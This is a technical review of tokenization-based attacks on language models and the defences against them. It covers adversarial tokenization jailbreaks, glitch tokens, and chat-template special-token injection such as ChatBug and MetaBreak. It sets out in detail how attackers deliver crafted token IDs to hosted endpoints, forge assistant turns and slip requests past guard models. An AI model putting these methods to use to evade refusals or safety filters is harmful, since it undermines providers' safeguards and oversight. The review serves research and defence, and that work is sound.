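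The table gives average StrongREJECT scores on AdvBench. StrongREJECT is an automatic judge that rates each response from 0 to 1 by how well it answers the harmful request, so the scores are not success rates.

| Attack | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (canonical tokenization) | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| GCG | 0.073 | 0.170 | 0.044 |
| AutoDAN | 0.060 | 0.429 | 0.239 |
| FFA | 0.022 | 0.109 | 0.447 |
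| Adversarial tokenization | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.214 |
| Adversarial tokenization + AutoDAN | 0.099 | 0.390 | 0.670 |

On Llama 3, adversarial tokenization scored almost four times as high as the next best single attack. It did much worse on Gemma 2, where AutoDAN scored highest by a wide margin and GCG scored slightly higher than adversarial tokenization. On one of the smaller sets, GCG scored 0.385 on Gemma 2, compared with 0.104 for adversarial tokenization. On OLMo 2, FFA and AutoDAN both scored higher than adversarial tokenization.

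Because adversarial tokenization doesn't change the text, an attacker can use it inside another attack. The researchers put the tokenizations they had already found into AutoDAN's prompts. This nearly tripled AutoDAN's score on OLMo 2, but on Llama 3 the combination did worse than adversarial tokenization alone. They suggest that Llama 3's safety training included known jailbreaks. If so, AutoDAN's text may have made the model more likely to refuse, which would also explain why AutoDAN did so badly on Llama 3 by itself.

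A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, also rated the responses, and the success rate is the share that received the highest harmfulness rating. Adversarial tokenization raised this rate from 1.06% to 23.65% on Llama 3, from 0.55% to 6.14% on Gemma 2 and from 0.29% to 10.79% on OLMo 2. These rates appear to count all 32 responses sampled for each request, rather than only the most harmful one. An attacker who could keep trying would therefore probably get at least one harmful answer to a larger share of the requests.

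The largest gains came in a test of prompt injection. In each prompt, a harmless, canonically tokenized request preceded an adversarially tokenized instruction to print an insult or a threat. Across 440 combinations, the average success rate rose from 6% to 77%, from 37% to 75% and from 24% to 48% on the three models. This goal is easier than a jailbreak because the search optimized for the exact phrase that the judge looked for.

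### Guards that receive the same tokens

Geh and colleagues also gave the tokenizations to two guard models. LlamaGuard shares a tokenizer with Llama 3 and ShieldGemma with Gemma 2, so each could take as input the token sequences the search had found for the matching chat model.

LlamaGuard missed 3.27% of the AdvBench requests under canonical tokenization and 16.15% under adversarial tokenization. On the smallest set, it missed 15 of 45 requests before the attack and 25 after it. The search did not optimise for fooling the guard, so these increases were a side effect.

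ShieldGemma's results are worse, mostly because it misses many harmful requests even without the attack. It missed 53.27% of AdvBench requests under canonical tokenization and 63.27% under adversarial tokenization, so an attacker has little reason to retokenize them. In a separate check on 100 harmful questions, ShieldGemma gave them an average probability of 21% of being unsafe, compared with LlamaGuard's 91%.

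The guards in this test received the altered token sequence directly. If an operator passes the prompt to the guard as text, the guard's tokenizer produces the canonical sequence, and the guard's miss rate should return to its level for canonical tokenization.

### How models read tokenizations they never trained on

The attack works only if the model still understands the request. Models are trained almost entirely on canonical tokenizations, so a non-canonical one could easily have been unintelligible to them. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) measured how much of their ability models retain with non-canonical tokenizations on twenty English benchmarks, mostly question answering.

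| Model | Performance kept, random tokenization | Performance kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The often-quoted figures for Qwen are the best of the three. The models rank in the same order on canonical text, so better models seem to handle non-canonical tokenization better. Performance on some tasks even improved. Llama 3.1 8B got 36.5% of additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers right with its normal tokenization, which groups digits in threes from the left. Grouping them from the right, as thousands separators do, raised accuracy to 70.2%.

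In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside three models. They gave the models questions split into single characters and, at every layer, listed the five vocabulary entries that best matched the vector at each position. They counted a word's canonical token as recovered if it appeared in any of these lists. At the best layer, the models had recovered between 51% and 97% of the tokens, depending on the model and benchmark.

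To find out whether the models use these recovered words, the team removed them. For a token with direction w in the network's vector space, they replaced the vector h at each of its letters with

h − ⟨h, w⟩ w

which takes out the part of h that points along w. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this from the early layers onwards and hardly changed when they started late. Blocking attention between letters of the same word in the early layers also hurt both recovery and accuracy. So the models appear to assemble words from letters early on and then work with the words.

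Token recovery does not explain why some model families lose less accuracy than others. Qwen 2.5 7B recovered only about half the tokens but lost at most 9.1 points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered more tokens and lost over 30 points on every benchmark.

A model can also understand the words without processing them as it would normal text. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to repeat words given in non-canonical form, it got 92% right. But when it had to pick out the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was correct but unusually tokenized, it chose correctly only 55.8% of the time, close to guessing. Similarly, in the prompt injection test, Llama 3 often printed a misspelled version of the phrase the attacker wanted.

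Models handle non-canonical tokenization better in English than in many other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested models in 27 languages on six tasks. Random tokenization reduced performance by an average of about 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. Performance fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces. Most of the loss remained when the researchers used only tokenizations within 5% of the canonical length, so longer inputs were not the main cause.

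This may make a request in Basque or Hungarian harder for the model to understand, and so make a useful answer less likely, but it may also weaken refusals. Geh and colleagues attacked in English, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

### Does safety training cover only the canonical form?

Geh and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the difference in scale between pre-training and safety training. Pre-training uses so much text that the meaning a model learns for a word carries over to the word's non-canonical tokenizations. Safety training comes later and uses far less data, all of it canonically tokenized, so refusal carries over less.

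"Canonical only" is too strong if taken literally. Even after a search designed to produce compliance, fewer than a quarter of Llama 3's responses on AdvBench, and about one in sixteen of Gemma 2's, received GPT-4o-mini's top harmfulness rating. Many of the rest may be poor answers rather than refusals, but it would be surprising if refusals had not carried over at all.

Zheng and colleagues found that models before instruction training respond to input tokenized into single characters with near-nonsense, full of odd spellings. Models learn to answer such input fluently during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which they learn from example requests and responses. Those examples use the canonical tokenization, and the stage is small compared with pre-training. If this stage can teach a model to answer strangely tokenized requests, one might expect similar training to teach it to refuse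 them.

The jailbreak results are also hard to interpret because the search selects directly for compliance, as GCG does with extra text in canonical form. Finding a weakness after a long search is therefore little evidence of what caused it. Random tokenizations are a fairer test because they are not selected for compliance. Before building their search, Geh and colleagues sampled random tokenizations of one request for malware, and the canonical form tended to get the lowest harmfulness scores on all three models. This result fits their explanation, but it comes from only one request.

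Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had already come across the same effect in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, while testing BPE-dropout, which skips a random share of merges, as a defence to break up adversarial suffixes. With 40% of merges skipped, the success rate of harmful requests without any suffix rose from 6% to 11% on Vicuna and from 31% to 33% on Guanaco, and fell from 78% to 73% on Falcon. Vicuna is a more informative case than Falcon, which rarely refused anyway, but its rise of five points is modest. Random splitting probably does weaken refusals, though by much less than the attack's best results suggest.

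If the explanation is right, training on varied tokenizations should help. Steger, Li and colleagues tested this in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), using a Llama model of about a billion parameters and questions about the letters in words. After fine-tuning on canonical text, the model answered 94% of the questions correctly. A search like the one by Geh and colleagues, but aimed at wrong answers instead of harmful ones, cut accuracy to 6.1%. When the model was fine-tuned on randomly sampled tokenizations instead, its accuracy under attack was 69.6%.

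This is the best support for the idea that training on one tokenization of a text leaves the others vulnerable, but it is indirect. Questions about letters are unusually sensitive to how a word is split into tokens, and giving a wrong answer about spelling is different from failing to refuse a harmful request.

Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,116 English science questions, with up to thirty tokenizations of each. Accuracy on randomly tokenized questions rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, which they present as a gain in robustness. But accuracy on canonically tokenized questions also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the relative loss from random tokenization stayed at about 8.6%. Fine-tuning therefore improved the model's accuracy without making it less sensitive to tokenization.

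The decisive experiment would be to train a model to refuse harmful requests in many tokenizations and then run the adversarial search on it. Jain and colleagues suggested such training in 2023, but none of these studies carried it out.

### Who can deliver the tokens

For each of thousands of candidate tokenizations, the attacker needs the probability that the model will give a particular reply, which the attacker has chosen in advance. Anyone with the model's weights can compute these probabilities from the logits without using gradients. Geh and colleagues note that many closed models restrict this information.

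To deliver an adversarial tokenization, an attacker must be able to send tokens instead of text, which some services allow. OpenAI's documentation for its completions endpoint allows arrays of tokens as prompts and names three older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Fireworks AI's *POST /completions* accepts an "already tokenized prompt" as integers. A page hosted by Mintlify describes the same option for vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. An attacker could therefore download an open-weight model, search for an adversarial tokenization on their own computer and send the resulting integers to a company that hosts the same model. The integers would not work against a model with a different vocabulary, where they stand for other pieces of text.

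A text-only interface blocks the attack completely, because the server tokenizes the typed request canonically and the chosen split is lost.

A server that accepts token numbers can get the same protection by retokenizing, which means decoding the numbers to text and tokenizing the text again. But different token numbers can decode to the same string, which complicates this defense. In Gemma 2, for example, 330 and 235317 both decode to "q". Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

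The huge count for Llama 3 could come from fewer than 800 vocabulary entries, since n entries that share one string make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Many of these entries are probably fragments of characters. Byte-level vocabularies contain such fragments, and a decoder shows them as the same replacement mark when it handles them one at a time. Decoding the whole byte sequence together would avoid most of these replacement marks.

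Where real duplicate tokens remain, retokenizing erases the difference between them, so the model may receive different token IDs from those an honest customer sent. The defence still blocks the attack, because the model receives the canonical tokenization of the text. The server could instead compare the submitted sequence with the retokenized one and reject the prompt if they differ. Both approaches would prevent customers from using the digit grouping that improved Llama 3.1's arithmetic, and neither affects someone who runs the model on their own computer.

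Retokenization can mean restoring a prompt's canonical tokenization, but Jain and colleagues used the word for random splitting, which moves prompts away from the canonical form. Their splitting cut the success rate of adversarial suffixes on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but it made plain harmful requests succeed more often. A server that restores the canonical form protects against adversarial tokenization but does not change an adversarial suffix.

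One small gap remains even with text-only access, because models sometimes write non-canonical tokens and then read them as part of the conversation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research* says this happens with 0 to 5% of tokens, depending on the context. When the commenter asked Llama 3.2 1B to write "key" immediately followed by "board", the model used two tokens instead of the usual one in all eight cases where it produced "keyboard". The commenter reports no jailbreak that uses this behavior. An attacker would have to get the model to write out a harmful request in particular pieces, and the server would have to keep those tokens without retokenizing them.

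## Under-trained tokens in the vocabulary

Adversarial tokenization combines familiar tokens in unfamiliar ways, but most vocabularies also contain tokens that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. Researchers call these under-trained tokens or, because of their effects, glitch tokens. An attacker can deliver them through a text-only interface, because they are part of the tokenizer's canonical encoding of the right string.

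### Strings that GPT-3 could not repeat

In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, researchers on an AI safety training programme, were grouping the tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-J by their embeddings. GPT-J is an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary. The same odd strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the opening space is part of the token), kept turning up near the centres of unrelated groups.

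Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found that GPT-3 models could not reliably repeat these strings. The models returned other words, evaded the request or insulted Watkins. Replies also varied at temperature 0, where the same prompt should always give the same reply. Rounding errors can cause such variation with ordinary prompts too. By 14 February OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but GPT-3 models in its developer playground still had the problem.

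The pair's follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), tested 85 of the strings on three GPT models. All three repeated them less reliably than they did ordinary English words or nonsense strings of letters and digits. Strangeness alone does not explain the difference, because a tokenizer splits a nonsense string into small pieces that the model has processed many times, but it turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into a single token that the model had hardly processed.

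In a reader's experiment described in the discussion of *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, ChatGPT's ability to repeat the word rawdownload depended on how the word was tokenized. After a space, the tokenizer split it into " raw" and "download", and ChatGPT repeated it correctly. When the word stood in quotation marks, the tokenizer produced one under-trained token, and ChatGPT returned "LL".

### How a token misses its training

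Developers often train the tokenizer and the model on different text. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text gets its own token, even if it is rare in the model's training data. Several such strings in GPT vocabularies are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards one comment at a time. Willison (2023) notes that one member, davidjl123, had posted there 163,477 times. GPT-4's vocabulary had a token for " davidjl", which the model misread as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The developers had probably filtered most of the forum's comments out of the model's training data.

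A single document can be enough to add odd tokens to a vocabulary. StarCoder2, a code model, has public training data, so *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) could trace its odd tokens to their origins. Several came from one file that demonstrated very long variable names in Java, and several others came from a list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect.

BPE also keeps the intermediate fragments it merges into longer tokens. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome", which BPE created while building the token for the username " TheNitromeFan". The tokenizer encodes the full username as a single token, so the model receives the fragment only in the rare text where it appears on its own.

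The lack of training affects how the model processes a token and how it produces one. A token's input embedding gets useful updates only when the token appears in the input. Otherwise it keeps its random starting value or, if the developers use weight decay, shrinks towards zero. On the output side, the model computes the logit of token i as h · u_i, where h is the network's final vector and u_i is the token's output embedding. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step at which i is not the correct next token changes u_i to

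u_i − η p_i h

A token that is never the correct next token gets only these subtractions, which lower its logit and push all such tokens in a similar direction. A request to repeat it can therefore fail both because its input embedding carries little information about the string and because the model gives the matching output token almost no probability.

### Finding the tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo, of the AI company Cohere, used these effects to develop a detection method. They start by decoding each token to text and tokenizing that text again. If this produces a different token, ordinary text can never produce the original, so they set it aside as unreachable. They also exclude tokens that contain only part of a character, because these are hard to put into a test prompt.

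They then rank the remaining tokens by how untrained their embeddings look. In most models the input and output embeddings are separate, and the indicator is the length of the input embedding, with short ones the most suspicious. Some models use one table for both. For these, Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, such as numbered placeholders, and compute each token's cosine distance from the average u_ref:

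1 − (u_i · u_ref) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_ref‖)

A distance near 0 means that the token's embedding points the same way as those of the unused tokens.

Finally, they test the most suspicious 2% of tokens by prompting the model with repetitions that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They count a token as confirmed under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt.

To see what the 2% cut-off misses, they ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo v1.7 7B. This confirmed 191 under-trained tokens, 175 of which were already on the shortlist of 993. The indicators also correlated strongly with how often each token appeared in OLMo's training data, which is public.

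The table gives some of their 2024 results.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Origin of the tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 / 999 | Its own |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | GPT-2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 / 993 | Its own, trained on the model's data |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 / 639 | Its own |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | OpenAI's, with 28,000 additions |
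| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | OpenAI's, with about 50,000 additions |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 / 5,117 | Its own |

Large vocabularies tend to have more under-trained tokens, but the match between the tokenizer's training data and the model's seems to matter as much. GPT-NeoX, whose training data matched its tokenizer's, had 10 under-trained tokens. OLMo used the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it had more than seventeen times as many. GPT-J likewise had three times as many as GPT-2 XL, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed under-trained tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. This second comparison is weaker evidence because GPT-2 shares one embedding table between input and output and GPT-J does not.

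The number of under-trained tokens doesn't depend on the vocabulary alone. Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens, about four times as many as Gemma 7B, which uses the same vocabulary. The figure for Qwen1.5 is probably too low, since 83% of the tested tokens failed and more are likely to lie beyond the 2% cut-off.

Other detection methods also rely on the model's internals. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that searches for clusters of embeddings and needs 73.4% fewer queries than testing every token. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to look for tokens that make the model's next prediction most uncertain.

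### Searching with text alone

Someone without the weights can ask the model to repeat each entry in its vocabulary. With Llama 3, that would take about 128,000 short prompts instead of 2,540, which is tedious but affordable. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes such a search of DeepSeek's 128,000 tokens. It turned up " Nameeee", which the models mistook for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

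This works only if the attacker has the list of tokens. OpenAI publishes its vocabularies, and other developers have built open models that use them, so Land and Bartolo could take candidate tokens from the open models and try them on closed models. Every OpenAI model before GPT-4o mishandled many of them. An attacker can still use this method on GPT-5, because it shares a vocabulary with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

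Anthropic had published a tokenizer for Claude 2 but not for Claude 3. Land and Bartolo searched the Claude 2 vocabulary for long tokens contained in longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" in "iCandidateFaciNum". Some of these caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer.

An attacker who doesn't know the tokenizer can only try strings that caused trouble in other models. garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, tests a fixed list of such strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". A model with a newer vocabulary may split these into ordinary tokens, so passing the test is weak evidence that the model has no under-trained tokens of its own.

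Text-only access also makes causes hard to establish. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a 2026 forum post, describes a short prompt that made Claude Opus 5 write what looked like other users' messages. At least one later paper cites it as a case of glitch tokens. But the prompt is an unfinished phrase in ordinary words, and the post attributes the output to the model treating the phrase as text to complete.

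### Current models

The most recent large count is in *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). It asked each of ten models to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters, and classed a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this definition, glitch tokens make up 11.9% of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary and 13.8% of Gemma 4 31B's.

These percentages do not mean that the problem has grown since 2024. They include spelling and letter-counting errors, which are common because models receive tokens instead of characters. Counting only failures to repeat a token lowers the figures to 6.8% for Qwen3.8 and 8.3% for Gemma 4. The repetition test is still much broader than Land and Bartolo's. It found 11,733 failures in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with their 556 in Llama 3 8B, partly because it covers the whole vocabulary, includes fragments of characters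 and requires an exact match. Many of the 11,733 are probably tokens that the model saw in training but handles imperfectly.

Still, the failures affect more than artificial tests. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", a name connected with a library of web icons. One model described it as a fort-building game, but gave the right answer when the name contained a space. Across five models, only 39.5% of attempts to copy a sentence containing a sampled glitch token were exact. The study gives no rate for similar sentences with ordinary tokens, so some of these errors may have other causes.

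### Removing the tokens

Under-trained tokens are easiest to prevent before the model is trained. Land and Bartolo advise developers to train the tokenizer on text that resembles the model's training data, process both datasets the same way, and check for under-trained tokens after a small test run. Replacing the vocabulary removes old glitch tokens but can introduce new ones. For example, OpenAI's new tokenizer for GPT-4o contained phrases that apparently came from Chinese advertisements.

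Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token is meant to make the tokenizer produce smaller, better-trained pieces, but in a finished model it can also break ordinary tokens built from the glitch token. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.8, the share of glitch tokens rose from 11.9% to 12.7%. For example, the tokenizer builds the ordinary token "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". Without the merge, it split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model failed the test on it.

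Their own method, GlitchPatch, keeps the merges unchanged and, after normal tokenization, replaces each known glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string. It relies on the model's ability to read non-canonical tokenizations, which adversarial tokenization also exploits. For each glitch token, a search tries up to eight replacements on the model and stores the best one that passes a further check.

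GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.1% of glitch tokens. The other methods in the comparison change the model itself. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li) adds a small trained module and repaired 70.7%. GlitchEdit, an earlier method from Tang's team, blends a token's embedding with those of ordinary neighbours and repaired 58.4%. *GlitchProber* (2024) corrects the network's internal values as it runs and repaired 24.6%. GlitchPatch cannot help when no other tokens spell the string, as with 5% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens. Developers also have to rebuild its list whenever they change the weights.

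### What an attacker gains

The best-established harm is wrong or garbled output. An attacker could plant a glitch token in a file name or database entry that an AI agent has to copy, but the studies here test single replies, not this kind of attack. Accidental harm is probably uncommon, since only 1.9% of the questions in four general benchmarks contained a glitch token by Tang and colleagues' broad definition. GlitchPatch altered the input for 489 of these questions across the ten models and changed whether the answer was correct in seven of those.

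Under-trained tokens can also waste computation. Land and Bartolo saw some replies from older OpenAI models collapse into repetition, and a reply that doesn't stop on its own uses computing time until it reaches a length limit. They did not measure how much computing time this wastes, but a provider can reduce it by setting a low limit.

The evidence for using these tokens against filters consists of examples. Yeung writes that their impact on modern models is "often minimal", and that many now have embeddings of length zero. Such a token could still break up a word on a blocklist. If a filter rejects any prompt containing "penguin" and an attacker inserts an under-trained character in the middle of the word, the filter finds no match, while the model receives the two halves with almost nothing between them. Yeung shows a rare Chinese character replacing an "s" in a string given to Qwen3,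 but reports no success rate. A hyphen would also defeat an exact match, so it is unclear whether under-trained tokens work better than simpler edits.

The strongest claim is that glitch tokens undo refusal training. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GlitchEdit cut the average rate of unsafe output from 96.36% to 2.87%. The GlitchPatch study found a much lower starting rate. It put randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and an average of 23.4% of these requests produced unsafe output from Mistral 7B, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama 3.1 70B. An attacker who picked the most effective tokens might succeed more often.

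The GlitchPatch test has no results for the same requests without the added strings, but the repair is a partial control because it changed only the tokens and kept the text identical. It reduced the unsafe rate to 6.1%, which is fairly good evidence that the glitch tokens themselves weakened refusals, rather than the odd strings alone. The test is weaker evidence that glitch tokens lead the model to give useful answers to harmful requests, because the replies were at most 64 tokens long and the judge could assess little more than their openings.

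*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* also reports that the effect transfers between models with different tokenizers, including commercial models. Lack of training can explain this only if both vocabularies contain the same under-trained token, as many vocabularies derived from OpenAI's do. Otherwise, the second model receives the string as other tokens, which may be well trained. Consistent with this, Land and Bartolo could not carry candidate tokens over from Claude 2 to Claude 3. Any transfer between unrelated vocabularies therefore probably has another cause, such as the distracting effect of a meaningless string.

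## Chat-markup tokens on hosted models

Unlike under-trained tokens, which cause trouble because they hardly appear in the training data, the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation appear in every conversation a chat model was fine-tuned on. The model relies on them to distinguish its own words from the user's.

### How a chat template separates speakers

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write a prompt with one user message as

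x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where ⊕ joins token sequences, b and e mark the beginning and end of a turn, r₁ and r₂ name the user and the assistant, and m is the user's message. The prompt ends with the assistant's header, so the model continues with a reply. The user is supposed to control only m.

A user asks a chatbot to name a bird, and it answers "penguin". The user then asks which bird it named, and appends the text of an end-of-turn marker, an assistant header and the words "I named the ostrich". If the software treats all of this as ordinary text, the model receives a single user message and can still answer "penguin". If the tokenizer converts the markers into real special tokens, the model receives a short question followed by what appears to be its own reply. It will then probably answer "ostrich", because the forged markers have the same token IDs as genuine ones.

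*SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares the use of special tokens in attacks to SQL injection, an old attack in which a website runs part of a visitor's input as a database command. Forged markers can also harm the software around the model. *Token Injection* (Ding, Peng and Mu, 2025), presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference, described crashing inference software with special tokens. Hundreds of users may share one running copy of such software.

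### From ChatBug to MetaBreak

Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of breaking the template on eight models, using the harmful requests in AdvBench. One was to change or leave out the markers. The other was to continue the prompt past r₂, so that the assistant's turn already began with an agreement to help. With LlamaGuard 2 as the judge, plain requests never succeeded against Llama 3 8B. Leaving out all the markers raised the success rate to 50.0%, and a fixed, agreeable opening raised it to 84.2%. On Claude 3 Opus, the same opening raised it from 0.0% to 24.2%.

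Replacing Llama 3's template with another model's had almost no effect, and attacks succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. So Llama 3's refusals did not depend on its own exact markers, although it refused much less reliably when the prompt had no markers.

*Virtual Context* (2024) also injects the tokens that separate a user's prompt from the model's output. Both methods have a problem on a hosted chatbot, because the service puts its own markers around whatever the user types. If the message m contains a forged start to the assistant's reply, the service adds e, b and r₂ after m. The model then receives two assistant turns in a row, a pattern that may never have appeared in its training data, and it tends not to continue from the forged one.

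*MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B and Phi-4 14B on a local server that added the chat template as a hosted service would. On average, plain requests succeeded 28.0% of the time, ChatBug's forged opening 29.0% and Virtual Context 34.7%. ChatBug had a higher success rate in its original study, which used different models, but much of the decline is probably because the attacker no longer controlled the end of the prompt.

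MetaBreak avoids the problem by arranging the forged turns so that the service's extra header fits a regular pattern. The model then treats the forged agreement as its own and is more likely to go on to answer.

The same kind of markup can hide a request from a guard model, even if the guard doesn't follow the markup. When markers split a word that would reveal the request, a small guard may fail to reconstruct the word, while a larger target model can. TokenBreak exploits a similar difference in ability.

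### Results with and without a guard

Zhu and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests on 44 topics, and its judge model to compare MetaBreak with two methods that change the prompt's wording. PAP has GPT-4 rewrite the request persuasively, and GPTFuzzer repeatedly alters existing prompts to find an effective one. The table gives mean success rates across the four local models. In the tests with a guard, MetaBreak also used markers to break up sensitive words.

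| Method | No guard | LlamaGuard 3 | ShieldGemma | Prompt Guard | Mean of the three guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaBreak | 62.0% | 51.5% | 59.7% | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| PAP | 56.8% | 47.8% | 53.1% | 16.2% | 39.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 61.6% | 13.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% | 15.8% |

The published table lists the last two guards in the opposite order, which must be a mistake. Prompt Guard flagged every GPTFuzzer prompt, so it is the guard against which GPTFuzzer had no successes.

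Without a guard, MetaBreak, PAP and GPTFuzzer did about equally well on average but differed on individual models. MetaBreak reached 87.3% on Llama 3.3 but only 45.2% on Qwen 2.5, where PAP reached 71.1%. GPTFuzzer was far ahead on Gemma 2, with 82.3%. Adding MetaBreak's forged turns raised PAP's average to 81.1% and GPTFuzzer's to 81.8%, both higher than the average of any single method.

With a guard, MetaBreak's leads of 11.6 and 34.8% over PAP and GPTFuzzer are percentage-point differences between the means in the last column. Most of the lead over PAP comes from Prompt Guard; with the other two guards, MetaBreak was ahead of PAP by only 3.7 and 6.6 points. Prompt Guard also flagged 99.8% of the plain requests, which contained no jailbreak, so it may flag a lot of harmless text too. Zhu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. Their guards screened only the prompts, and a guard that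 also checked replies might have stopped some of the successful attacks.

The 28.0% success rate for plain requests is high because SORRY-Bench includes fairly mild ones, such as drafting a lease for a house in New Jersey. MetaBreak did especially well on such direct writing tasks because it doesn't change the request's wording. GPTFuzzer tended to get instructions for writing a lease instead of the lease itself.

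The judge's errors also favoured PAP. For each method, Zhu and colleagues checked by hand 25 responses that the judge had labelled successes and 25 that it had labelled failures. They rejected 40% of the successes for PAP, 20% for GPTFuzzer and 16% for MetaBreak. They also found that 20% of the failures for MetaBreak were really successes, compared with 8% for GPTFuzzer and none for PAP. Correcting the results without a guard for these errors gives success rates of roughly 60% for MetaBreak, 52% for GPTFuzzer and 34% for PAP. The samples are small, so the corrected rates are rough, but PAP's success rate is probably lower than the other two. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the judge underestimated MetaBreak, but the corrected figure does not support this.

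Most of the attack's advantage over plain requests comes from the special tokens themselves. When the team replaced each one with a random ordinary token, the average success rate without a guard fell from 62.0% to 28.6%, about the same as for plain requests. Safety training can still prevent harmful answers after a forged agreement. Of 190 failed attempts the team examined, 28.4% were direct refusals, and in another 38.9% the model continued from the forged opening but gave only harmless advice.

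### Who can forge a turn

The attack suits open-weight models that other companies host, because anyone can look up such a model's template and type its markers into a chat window without running the model. The team first sent a harmless test prompt with a marker in the middle of a word, which indicated that neither Poe nor HuggingChat removed special tokens from users' text. They then tried the attack on five chatbots on these platforms. Success rates ranged from 39.8% on Phi-4 to 94.1% on Llama 3.1 405B. Plain requests to the Llama model had succeeded 13.6% of the time.

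When a chatbot is built on a closed model, its template is normally secret, so the attacker doesn't know which characters to type. Zhu and colleagues consider direct forging infeasible in this case.

Many closed models also have a chat API, which usually doesn't store the conversation. The caller sends the whole conversation with each request, labelling each message as the user's or the assistant's, and the service adds the markers. An attacker can therefore make up an assistant message and have the service mark it as genuine. This counts as grey-box access, although the attacker needs no knowledge of the tokenizer. Zhu and colleagues used this access to attack two models with MetaBreak, which succeeded 55.5% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 59.1% on Claude Opus 4. Plain requests succeeded about 23% of the time on each. PAP did better on GPT-4.1, at 67.5%. Across all seven services, MetaBreak averaged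 59.8%, PAP 51.6% and GPTFuzzer 43.5%.

### Parsing, deleting and training

The cleanest defence is to tokenize the user's text separately, with special tokens switched off. A string that spells a marker then becomes a few ordinary tokens for brackets and letters, so it can't end a turn. The user can still ask about chat templates.

To do this, the software has to keep track of which characters came from the user, but many programs lose that information when they paste the message into the template. llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models, now has a template engine with "input marking", a feature meant to protect against special-token injection. The engine flags each string from the user, and the flag survives changes such as conversion to capitals. The developers of Minja, another template library built for programs like llama.cpp, say that fixing the "glaring" prompt-injection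 risks of chat templates is not one of their goals. So a host's protection may depend on which library it installed. Safe parsing doesn't help on a server that accepts token numbers, because the attacker can send a marker's number directly.

Deleting every marker string from the user's text is simpler, but it damages legitimate messages about templates. A single pass can also join the remaining text into a new marker, just as deleting "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab". Even so, in the local tests without a guard, deletion cut MetaBreak's success rate to 26.4%, slightly below that of plain requests.

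Zhu and colleagues still consider deletion insufficient, because an attacker can replace each marker with an ordinary token that affects the model in a similar way. They look for the ordinary token whose embedding v₂ is closest to the marker's embedding v₁, by the distance

d(v₁, v₂) = ‖v₁ − v₂‖

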